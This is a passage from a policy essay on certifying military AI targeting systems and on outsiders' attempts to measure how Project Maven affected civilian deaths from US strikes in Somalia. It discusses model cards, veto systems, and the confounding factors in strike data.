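In April 2026, ARI proposed requiring developers to certify AI systems before winning a contract. The systems would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A model card, a standard summary of an AI model, would list the tests performed, representative training data, known failure modes and suitable uses. ARI reasons that weaknesses in an AI system are mostly design problems, and that once a system is fielded, it is largely too late to change how well people can oversee it.

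An auditor with cards for both the recommender and the veto could spot a training collection listed on both. But each card describes only one system, and two systems with excellent cards can still fail on the same sites. The certification would be more useful for a veto if the veto's card also named the recommender used in the test and gave the conditional miss rate, the number of wrong nominations and the number of separate causes behind them.

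Hudson criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would produce well-investigated cases, but only of errors that every safeguard had missed.

### What outsiders can learn from early Maven

Outsiders have tried to measure the effect of AI on civilian harm without access to military records. Shabibi's study for Airwars, also published by The Intercept, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived at a base there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures:

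| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the number of strikes, which increased 2.4 times. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes with civilian casualties also rose, but with so few strikes, a difference this large would occur by chance roughly one time in four.

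At about the same time, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a requirement of near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without Maven. Better detection could also have prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules.

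The count of strikes is uncertain too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. The warning concerns data from 2023, when more foreign forces may have been active, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to identify even the attacker.

Judging a veto this way would be even harder, because a strike that it stops leaves no crater or witnesses. Outsiders could at best count some of the mistaken strikes it failed to stop, and none of those it prevented. Even a complete list of mistaken strikes would not give the conditional miss rate, because the total number of wrong nominations appears only in the military's own logs.
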